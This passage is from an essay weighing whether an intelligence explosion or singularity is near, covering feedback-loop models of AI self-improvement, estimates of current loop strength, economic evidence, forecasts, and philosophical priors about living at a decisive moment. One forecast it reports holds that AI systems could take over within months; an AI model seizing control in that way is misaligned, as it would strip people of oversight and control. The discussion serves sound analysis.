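| 5th | 27.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 10th | 77.8 months | 1.9 months |
| All ten together | About 30 years | About 4 years and 8 months |

The two laboratories look exactly alike in the first year. In the growing loop, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 months, so it has a finite-time singularity like the one in von Foerster's population formula. The fading loop has no singularity, even though AI speeds up research by 30 per cent at every step.

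Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this as a single number, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. On a logarithmic scale, gains build on one another only when the number is above 1. It is about 0.56 for the fading loop and 1.8 for the growing loop. In his basic model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing this number, and he concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. The number also has no fixed connection with the AI's intelligence, so a laboratory could exceed 1 before it had human-level AI, or have human-level AI and remain below 1.

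A growing loop might not come near infinity. New models take time to train and test, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that economic models have neglected this "generation time" and so make infinite growth look too easy. Suppose the second laboratory can never produce a new generation in less than three months. From the eighth doubling onwards, each doubling would take three months, so improvement would be extraordinarily fast, at sixteenfold a year, but only exponential.

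Research may also get harder more abruptly than in the example. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a piece of software already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, nobody can do more than double its efficiency. AI might improve such software quickly, after which further progress might depend on work that AI cannot help with. Growth would then spurt and die away, and for a few months the spurt might be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion.

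### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to find out which kind of loop exists today by multiplying three quantities. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They put the return on research effort at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities at 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. They have almost no evidence for the third quantity, the effect of better AI on research, but they can work out how large it would have to be. For the product of the three to reach 1, a rise of one point in the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 × 6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1). Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15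 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To compare this with actual progress, they took the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported for Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That gives about 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have meant a more than ninefold gain. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that AI is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. They add that the effect has been increasing, so the average since early 2025 may understate the effect of the newest models.

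The threshold is less certain than the two figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they cite is ten times. If we use that estimate in their formula and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would exceed it. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase in AI coding suggests, the threshold rises. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess that new data could easily overturn. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists say that they "can't rule out a substantial acceleration".

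Naam is more confident that the loop is too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that less than twice as strong would be enough. Different estimates of how much AI helps researchers today could explain most of the gap. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains replace the fourfold gain in the economists' formula, the loop would have to be about four to seven times as strong, which is close to Naam's range.

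A company might try to make up for a weak loop by running enormous numbers of AI researchers at once. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this speeds up work much more than it helps solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents soon brings little further improvement on hard problems. He admits that there are few such experiments. They are also a poor guide to what large groups of better models could do, since the first agents to work together were much less capable than those of 2026.

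Computing power may be a firmer limit. Some improvements in algorithms only help when companies train larger models, so an AI that discovered them would still have to wait for more chips and electricity. Local opposition can lengthen the wait, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Data may be scarce too. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Most other work has no such automatic check.

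### Little sign of it in the economy

If "singularity" means a sharp acceleration of economic growth, we can look for it in economic statistics. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, which we would expect if machines were replacing people. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) summarises his results as tending to show that the singularity is not near.

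Nordhaus carried out his tests long before current AI, but newer evidence from firms supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which would be welcome but far from an explosion.

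These results are strong evidence against the claim that an economic singularity is already happening, but weaker evidence against the claim that one is near, because AI research could speed up for some time before the effects showed in other industries. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that the rest of the economy would pay for. Narrow abilities are enough to sustain the loop in which AI improves AI. An AI could become superhuman at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, and still be only modestly useful in a hospital or on a building site.

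The same distinction limits what an acceleration in the laboratories would prove. METR found that the pace doubled on well-specified tasks, but warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. If the gains stay within such tasks, AI research could accelerate sharply without transforming the economy, let alone the human species.

### Has it already begun?

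Several industry leaders say that AI has started to improve itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. Clark wrote in 2026 that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". Others, such as Naam, deny that an intelligence explosion is under way. The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests, because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things.

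| What "recursive self-improvement" means | Who uses it this way | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to making better AI | Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk | Yes |
| AI designs and builds its successor without people | Anthropic | No, by Anthropic's own account |
| The feedback is strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | Nathan Lambert | Not shown |

The examples of usage come from METR's note. Under Musk's definition, the process began years ago and almost any technology would qualify, because engineers have long used computers to design computers. Anthropic's definition is much stricter, and the company says, "We are not there yet". But even in a fully automated laboratory, the process could fade, as in the example above. Only the definition in the last row implies an explosion.

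Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts this will happen. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that every added agent and chip will bring more waste and repetition. He expects that progress will, in retrospect, look more linear than exponential. His argument resembles the "complexity brake" that Allen and Greaves raised against Kurzweil. Lambert's case would be more convincing if he could say how much efficiency is lost in each round of self-improvement, because a loop with losses can still grow if the gains are larger.

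Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reviews further arguments on both sides. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research is surprisingly like mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at simple addition to solving problems that experts had failed to solve. He expects the persistence that helped AI in mathematics to uncover many easy improvements in AI itself. His comparison gives a good reason to expect a burst of progress, but it doesn't show that the burst would continue, since easy improvements eventually run out.

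Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the pace of change by calling on the industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September 2026, while METR's researchers were working at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters of a voluntary slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Support from so many rival companies suggests that their leaders take the risk seriously. But they also gain from a reputation for having nearly unstoppable technology, and Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. Their statements are therefore much weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

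### Forecasts of different events

METR's report led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz discusses new predictions by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz gave a somewhat below 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research would arrive in 2027, a lower estimate than the AI Futures Project's. He complained that many people were reacting to a report that only confirmed what the companies had been saying for months.

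The forecasts in the next table look like rival answers to one question, but they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | AI can do tasks that take a person about 100 hours | A reasonable expectation for the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| Mowshowitz | A superintelligence able to automate all AI research | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
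| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance the field | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI that could build its own successor unaided | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts surveyed in 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as before | 20% by 2029 |
| Superforecasters surveyed in 2025 | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |

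"Effective compute" combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, so this forecast comes closest to measuring an explosion. It also has the lowest probabilities. Experts and superforecasters gave these in August 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR found, and might well give higher ones now. But METR's estimate, which covers one company and uses a different measure, is about twice the earlier pace, still less than three times.

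Differences of opinion about the technology explain only part of the spread in dates. A person could accept nearly every row without contradiction. AI might do weeks-long tasks in 2027 and build its own successor in 2028, but still be unable to do every job more cheaply than a person until 2042, because that would also require cheap robots and AI that had learned many kinds of work that leave no record to train on. The dates also depend on how the question is worded, as the surveys of AI researchers showed.

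A forecast of AGI is a weaker claim than a forecast of a singularity, though it is often quoted as one. AGI is a level of ability, and AI could reach it through steady or even slowing progress. An explosion depends on whether progress speeds up afterwards.

In Kendiukhov's model, human-level AI does not always lead to a singularity. He assumes that computers in about 2020 had a hundredth of the power of a human brain and were doubling in power every 18 months, so they match the brain in about 2030. From then on, AI designs its own successors. If its rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, this never happens. The two versions are identical until 2030, so progress before then could not show which was correct. Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an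 illustration, and they rely on the same doubtful step from computing speed to intelligence as Kurzweil's.

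## How likely is it that we live at the decisive moment?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries and may exist for many more, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the decisive one. One can doubt a near singularity for this reason without examining technological trends or machines. Philosophers disagree about how much the coincidence should count against the claim.

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors, and that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. William MacAskill, also a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this claim is probably false, and notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) that Parfit asserted it in his books without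 arguing for it. MacAskill first made his case in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), and revised it for a book chapter published in 2022.

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending one extra unit of resources then instead of investing it for later. This depends on what people know as well as on what is at stake. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential, and neither would people living through a transformation that nobody could steer. Someone could therefore expect a singularity soon and still reject the claim that we live at the hinge of history.

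### A prior of one in a million

MacAskill begins with a prior, the probability we should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence for it. In the 2019 post he supposed that civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, until the last stars form. That gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is one in a million.

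To update a prior on new evidence, we multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. Raising the probability to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, would require evidence about 110,000 times more likely if this is the most influential century than if it is not.

For comparison, MacAskill gives a factor of about 3 for a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, and 100 for evidence that statisticians call "decisive". The case for our century consists mostly of informal arguments about future technology, and he doubts that they deserve more weight than a good trial.

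Bayes factors above 100,000 are not rare. If you read the order of a shuffled pack of cards, you rightly believe what you see, although the prior probability of that order was about 1 in 10⁶⁸. MacAskill replies that some improbable claims are also "fishy". If the cards came out in perfect order, you would suspect that nobody had shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the most important time ever, it is more likely that you made a mistake in your reasoning than that you really do live at that time.

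MacAskill also estimated how often such mistakes occur. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-looking evidence that they lived at the hinge, such evidence turns up by accident about 1 per cent of the time, and its Bayes factor is at most 100. That would raise a prior probability of one in a million to only about one in 10,000. He thought one century in a hundred was cautious, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars could all have seemed decisive to people who lived through them.

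He raised his estimate above one in 10,000 because our time is unusual in ways that justify a higher starting point. In 2019 he put the probability between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but said these numbers felt made up and unstable.

### Should earlier centuries count for more?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on risks to human survival, replied below the post. He denied the premise that every century has an equal chance of being the decisive one. Human extinction and a permanent "lock-in" of one set of values can each happen only once. An early occurrence rules out later ones, so the first such event is more likely to come in an early century than in a late one.

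Ord's preferred prior resembles Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* periods, and we know nothing else about how often it happens, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next period. After 2,000 centuries, that is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people rather than years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so he put the chance of a pivotal event in the next century at about 1 in 20. A slightly different version of the rule halves both probabilities.

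| Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (MacAskill) | 111,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, counting only the first tenth of civilisation's history) | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 222 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 (Ord, counting people) | 2.1 | 84% |

Given the same evidence, the claim is almost certainly false in the first row and probably true in the last, so most of the disagreement is about the prior.

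MacAskill replied that Ord's rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under the rule, the first person would have had to give herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The rule's result also depends on whether we start counting at the first mammals, the first humans or the first cities. Ord responded that he would use the rule only when the future population is unknown or when one occurrence rules out later ones, which is not true of strength.

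Ord conceded that a pivotal event should already have happened on his prior, which gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without one. But he also saw a serious problem with MacAskill's prior, which implies almost no chance of extinction or lock-in during the next century. This is a problem because imagining how long humanity might last shouldn't be enough to establish that it is safe.

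Ord's prior is for a pivotal event happening this century, while MacAskill's is for this century being more influential than any other. A singularity would be an event, and it could happen in our lifetimes even if some later century mattered more. Ord's approach is therefore better suited to the question of whether a singularity is near, though it isn't very precise, since it gives either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20.

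### What if the future is short?

Mogensen (2022) denies that the hinge claim assumes a vast future in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill later published in *Analysis*. In his chapter, MacAskill defines the claim as the view that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, which implies that humanity will survive for a very long time. But Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

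The prior is much higher if a long future is not guaranteed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last, and a 90 per cent chance that it is the first of a million still to come. It is certain to be the most influential of the remaining centuries if it is the last, and has a one-in-a-million chance otherwise. The prior is therefore 10 per cent of 1 plus 90 per cent of one-millionth, or just over 10 per cent. In general, as Mogensen shows, the prior is the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries. Dividing 1 by the average of *N*, which is about 900,000 here, would wrongly give a prior of 1 in 900,000.

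The calculation is right, but it helps believers in a singularity less than it seems to. Nearly all of the 10 per cent comes from the case in which humanity dies out. If humanity survives, the chance is still one in a million. MacAskill's tiny prior therefore still applies to the view that humanity will survive and that choices made now will shape everything afterwards. Anyone who expects the singularity to open up a vast future holds that view.

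MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential as knowledge has grown. Knowledge is still growing, so we should expect later generations to be more influential than ours. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had never heard of most of the dangers that might end civilisation. They would have done more good by passing money on to us than by trying to improve the distant future directly.

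Mogensen objects that this argument relies on the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, which is itself improbable if we are random members of humanity. He also finds it odd to call earlier people less influential when everything we can do depends on what they did. MacAskill avoids this problem by excluding investment from his definition, but Mogensen finds no clear line between investing and spending directly.

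The trend could also stop. If somebody used advanced AI to lock in the world's values permanently in 2040, people in 2300 might know far more than we do but be unable to use that knowledge. Relying on the trend means assuming that no such lock-in will happen first, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

### Is there an ordinary view of the future?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks AI might set off an explosion in productivity this century that leads to the settlement of the galaxy. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and says the thought kept him sceptical for years. But in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he argues that a more modest view would not avoid the coincidence of living at a decisive moment.

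Karnofsky then considers someone who expects the same outcome but thinks it will take 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's whole history, the difference between the two views is less than one pixel, and on either view we are among the first of an enormous number of people. The alternative is that our descendants never spread through the galaxy. He gives this a probability of more than 50 per cent, but thinks being sure of it would require extraordinary confidence about technology, extinction or aliens.

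The last step of Karnofsky's argument is the weakest. Every other species on Earth has stayed on one planet, and most have died out, so it would not be very strange if humans did the same. But he needs only a reasonable chance that humans won't, and he is right that anyone who grants that chance has accepted that our position is unusual.

Karnofsky establishes that we live in an unusual period of perhaps 100,000 years, or 1,000 centuries. If the decisive century is equally likely to be any of them, the prior for ours is 1 in 1,000, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise the probability to about 9 per cent. His argument therefore removes most of the improbability in MacAskill's calculation, but it gives no reason to pick our century over the next one or the five-hundredth.

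MacAskill thinks the best reason to consider our time special is the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be brief, and inventions that decide humanity's future are more likely to appear while it lasts. But it could still last many centuries. His other main reason is that everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster or group can affect them all, but he thinks humanity might stay there for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

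### Gott's rule

Another way to reason from our place in history is to estimate when history will end. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a rule for this in the *Nature* paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. He assumed only that you are a random intelligent observer. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the centre of things. Gott argued that we should not expect to be in a special place, because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, and he applied the same idea to time.

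If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50 per cent chance that you are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long again. More generally, the chance that its remaining life is at least *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). There is a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

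In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) shows that this reasoning works only while you don't know the thing's age. Once you know it, your forecast must depend on how long such things usually last. For example, under the rule a 90-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of living to 180, and a president who took office yesterday has a 97.5 per cent chance of leaving within 39 days.

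Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that he tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* article appeared, and that his 95 per cent range was correct for 94.55 per cent of them, with one case still undecided. Caves would expect the same result, because the group included some leaders who had just taken office and others who were about to leave, and the errors for each kind balance out. The test doesn't show that the rule works for a particular leader whose time in office we know, and humanity is a similar case because we know roughly how old it is.

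Gott also applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996 he predicted with 95 per cent confidence that they would win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculated that their chance of winning by then was 10 per cent under Gott's rule, and 26 per cent if all the major-league teams were treated as equally good.

Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when we know of no typical time scale for the thing in question. We have at least rough ones for humanity. According to MacAskill, mammal species typically last around half a million years, and people have had nuclear weapons only since 1945. So the rule gives at best a crude starting point.

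### An ending within twenty years

Gott's rule gives a chance of *t*/(*age* + *t*) that something will end within the next *t* years. For a species 200,000 years old, the chance of ending within 20 years is 20/200,020, or 0.01 per cent.

But we can also count births. Mogensen conservatively estimates that at least 100 billion people have lived, and a widely used estimate is about 117 billion. At roughly 130 million births a year, another 2.6 billion people will be born in the next 20 years. The chance that human births will end before then is 2.6/(117 + 2.6), or about 2 per cent. This is more than 200 times the first answer, although both calculations use the same rule, species and 20-year period.

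| What we count | So far | In the next 20 years | Chance of an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 20 | 0.01% |
| Human births | 117 billion | 2.6 billion | 2% |
| Years since the first farming | 11,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Years since the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 20 | 20% |

The first two answers differ because population has grown so much. A year picked at random from human history probably falls when at most a few million people were alive, but a person picked at random probably lived in the last few thousand years. Gott's assumption that you are a random observer fits counting births better than counting years, but it doesn't settle which observers to include, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. We could add Neanderthals, or count only people who know enough to ask the question.

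The last two rows are about different things ending. An end to farming or nuclear weapons might be a catastrophe or good news. Anyone who wants a high probability can always find something recent to count from, such as the first chatbot.

Most people who predict a date for the singularity expect a transformation, for which Gott's rule gives no separate probability. If machines became the leading intelligence on Earth but people went on having children, the series of births would continue, so nothing would have ended under the rule. If everyone copied their minds into computers and stopped having children, the series would end just as it would in extinction, unless the copies belong in the reference class. In that case, history would continue with many more observers. The chance of a singularity could therefore be higher or lower than the rule's 2 per cent.

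### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the related doomsday argument, and Gott cited three of Leslie's papers in 1993. Their argument starts from a prior for how many people will ever live, so Caves's main criticism of Gott's rule does not apply to it.

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you give the smaller number a prior probability of 5 per cent. You then learn that you are roughly the 117-billionth person. If you are equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, the chance of having that position is one in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and one in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. That position is 1,000 times more likely with the smaller total, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

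Even the short history would not end soon. It still has 83 billion births to come, which would take about 640 years at the present rate. The doomsday argument makes a very long future less likely, but it gives no reason to expect the end in any particular decade.

MacAskill accepts a further principle that cancels the argument. Under this principle, you should weight possible histories by how many people they contain, because more people means more chances for you to be one of them. The long history has 1,000 times as many people, so this exactly reverses the change, and the probability returns to 5 per cent. The principle is controversial because it could also make you almost certain of a theory about the universe merely for implying more people. MacAskill's case against the hinge doesn't depend on whether the principle is right, because even if a long future is likely, we can still ask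 whether we are among the most influential people in it.

One reader of the 2019 post pointed out that living so early in a long history would itself be surprising. It could be luck, or the future could be short, or being early might not give people much influence. MacAskill also raised the possibility that people in the far future simulate the most important periods of their past, in which case anyone who seems to live in such a period is probably in a simulation. He preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments for living at the hinge of history are weak.

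### Does every generation think it is special?

Schmidhuber suspected that lists of milestones converge on the present because of how people remember history. In 1974 the media scholar Jib Fowles used the term chronocentrism for a broader tendency, the belief that one's own time matters more than any other. The Jerusalem Post's *Chronocentrism* traces a similar definition to Tom Standage's *The Victorian Internet*, a history of the telegraph.

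MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, who urged his king to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill thinks we also overrate the importance of our own time, because we can see what is happening around us but take past upheavals for granted and can't picture future ones. He adds that people who want more action against extinction, including himself, have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

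Surveys and experiments provide some indirect evidence that people overrate the importance of their own time. In 1989 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported that when Americans named the most important events of the past fifty years, they tended to choose ones from their own teens and twenties. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end of history illusion", in which people of all ages expected to change less in the next ten years than they had in the last ten. Both results show that people's view of time depends on their own position in it. But the first concerns only recent events and the second concerns personality and tastes, so neither measures how much people overrate their own century.

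A bias of this kind can explain why people believe the hinge claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. If people in every century thought they lived at the decisive time, the belief would be just as common in the decisive century as in the others. Its Bayes factor would be 1, meaning it would make the claim neither more nor less likely, so we should rely on the prior and our other evidence. MacAskill dislikes dismissing arguments by pointing to biases, and uses biases only as a reason to be cautious about evidence that is hard to judge.

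Bias can also make people too skeptical. Karnofsky spent years rejecting arguments about AI because their conclusion sounded too grand, but that is no reason to think any particular step in them is wrong. Li Si had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the opportunity he described was real. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and united China for the first time.

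## Are we in the last stage of a crisis?

Some people think our time is decisive because they believe humanity is in a crisis that is about to end. This claim is narrower than the claim that we live at the hinge of history, because an influential period could last for centuries, while the last stage of a crisis must end soon. To check it, we need a sign that distinguishes the last stage from earlier ones, and an idea of what we would see if the claim were false.

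### History as a birth

Terence McKenna argued for the end of history without relying on the timewave. In his talk *The Birth of a New Humanity* (McKenna, 1992), he described history as a "self-limiting process" that lasts only about 25,000 years. Before it began, he said, people were already as intelligent and creative as we are, and the Earth was in balance. In his account, each new level of complexity then arrived faster than the last, until technology became too powerful for the planet. We would have to "carry ourselves elsewhere", he said, or disease and climatic upheaval would eliminate us.

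McKenna compared this change to a birth and political activists to midwives, who can make a birth easier but do not cause it. He wanted his listeners to "act as though the salvation of the Earth is on our shoulders" while feeling that it would happen by itself.

McKenna took damage to the environment as the sign that the birth was close. In *Imagination in the Light of Nature* (McKenna, 1992), a talk he gave that October, he called the 1990s and the following decade "make-or-break". He told the audience to extend the curves for population growth, HIV infection, ozone depletion and ocean pollution, and concluded that "there is no middle way" between a nightmare and a transformation. In the other talk, he claimed that such curves "all go asymptotic and reach infinity".

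Several of these trends have since changed direction. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. New HIV infections peaked in the 1990s and have fallen by more than half. McKenna feared that disease would empty Africa, but its population has more than doubled since he said so. Carbon dioxide in the air has kept rising, so he had good reason to worry about the environment. But a trend that can't continue doesn't have to end in disaster or transformation, because people can change what they do. McKenna gave an example of such a change in the October talk, when he said that if every woman had only one child, the world's population would halve in about forty years without war or epidemics.

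The American futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard, who died in 2019, made the image of birth central to her teaching. In an interview reposted as *More from Barbara Hubbard* (Mishlove and Hubbard, 2007), she describes a vision she had in 1966. She saw the Earth as a living body gasping for breath, felt its pain, and heard the words "Our story is a birth." As a mother of five, she pointed out that pain is most intense just before a baby is born. She therefore took the world's suffering as a hopeful sign, and decades later she was still saying that "our crisis is a birth".

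Her essay *Conscious Evolutionaries* (Hubbard, 2004) divides history into three phases. "Pre-transition" ran from the first self-aware humans to the atomic bomb. "Transition" began in 1945, when people gained the power to destroy themselves or direct their own evolution. "Post-transition" will belong to a "universal humanity", which she elsewhere called *Homo universalis*. She felt we were entering "late transition", but she named no event or measurement that separates it from the earlier part.

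Hubbard's dates kept changing. In the interview, at 64, she cited environmentalists who gave people "30 years at most" to change their behaviour. She was born in December 1929, so that period ended by 2024. In a profile by Daniel (2012), she named 22 December 2012, her 83rd birthday, as "Day One" of the new era. She admitted the date was arbitrary and had nothing to do with the Maya calendar, calling it "just a good deadline". When asked what would happen if the day was a disappointment, she said something else would then want to happen and there would be other occasions.

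In an excerpt from the book *Conscious Evolution*, Hubbard (2015) wrote that the Earth had a "due date" in the second decade of the century, when humanity would awaken in a single moment. In the next paragraph she compared humanity to a baby that has already been born. She also warned that "our birth could be a death". Almost any course of events would fit this account, because the birth may be in the past or the future and may bring life or death.

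The comparison to birth also doesn't show that the end is near. A midwife can tell how far labour has progressed because people have watched many births. Hubbard conceded that we have never seen another planet go through such a transition, so nobody knows what its late stage looks like. Severe pain can also come from an illness, which may last for years and produce nothing new.

### Crises that force a new kind of order

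Unlike McKenna and Hubbard, who offer a metaphor, Alexander Panov and Akop Nazaretyan propose a mechanism. Panov lists revolutions separated by shrinking gaps that converge on a date, and both men interpret these revolutions as crises. In each crisis, a successful form of life or society grows until it undermines the conditions it depends on. It then declines or dies out, and a previously marginal form takes over.

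For example, early microbes released oxygen, which poisoned many of their neighbours and made room for organisms that could use it. Much later, hunters killed so many large animals that game ran short, and people turned to farming. Nazaretyan added that the more destructive human societies' technology becomes, the more self-restraint they need to survive. Cheap iron weapons made ancient wars bloodier, and he thought the moral teachings that spread around the time of Confucius and the Buddha were a response.

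Dobrolyubov gives the equation that students of this pattern use:

*t*ₙ = *t*\* − *T*/αⁿ

Here *t*ₙ is the date of revolution number *n*, *t*\* is the date of the singularity, *T* is the length of the whole process, and α is the factor by which each gap between revolutions is shorter than the one before. If *T* is 4 billion years and α is 2.67, Panov's value, revolution 19 comes about 32 years before the singularity, revolution 20 about 12 years before it, and revolution 21 a little over 4 years before it.

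A clear sign of the last stage is therefore that the gaps become shorter than the time a society needs to reorganise itself. No new order can emerge, spread across the world and exhaust itself within four years, so the acceleration has to stop. In a Spanish version of the argument, Panov and Belda call the approaching event "una crisis de crisis", a crisis of crises. Earlier crises led to faster change, but this one would end the acceleration, and what follows would depend entirely on how people behave. Nazaretyan (2018), in *The Polyfurcation Century* (a polyfurcation is a fork with several branches), likewise says the outcome depends on the generations now alive.

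If Panov's list is sound, the acceleration must stop, but it could stop without a crisis. The slowdown that Korotayev expects could come from smaller families and ageing populations.

The crisis reading is also hard to test. Dobrolyubov reports that people interpret the singularity either as a social catastrophe or as a transition to an unknown new state, so both collapse and triumph would count as confirmation. Only a long stretch of fairly ordinary history would count against it. Panov calculated a date of 2004, more than two decades ago, but a defender can switch to a later date that someone else has calculated.

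We could test the mechanism by checking whether a crisis came before each revolution. Archaeologists disagree about whether one came before farming. Some think hunger drove people to it, while others point out that it began where wild food was plentiful. The list is also a poor guide to our chances of survival, because we could only be here to compile it if life on Earth had survived every crisis on it.

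Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that the next revolution will change the species. The older entries include new kinds of organism, but the people who built the first cities and the first steam engines belonged to the same species as the hunters before them. A crisis this century might also end in new institutions rather than a new species.

### A crisis that comes round every lifetime

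William Strauss and Neil Howe, two American writers on generations, argued in *The Fourth Turning* (1997) that history in England and America runs in cycles about as long as a human life. Each cycle has four "turnings" of roughly twenty years. A confident High leads to a spiritual Awakening, then to an Unraveling in which institutions weaken, and finally to a Crisis that replaces the old civic order. They argued that the cycle repeats because each generation grows up in a different turning and reacts against its elders.

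Strauss and Howe expected the next Crisis to begin around 2005, reach its climax around 2020 and end around 2026. In *The Fourth Turning Is Here* (2023), Howe moved the start to 2008, the expected climax to around 2030 and the expected end to around 2033.

| Crisis | Years | Length in years | Years since the previous Crisis began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars of the Roses | 1459–1487 | 28 | |
| Spanish Armada | 1569–1594 | 25 | 110 |
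| Glorious Revolution | 1675–1704 | 29 | 106 |
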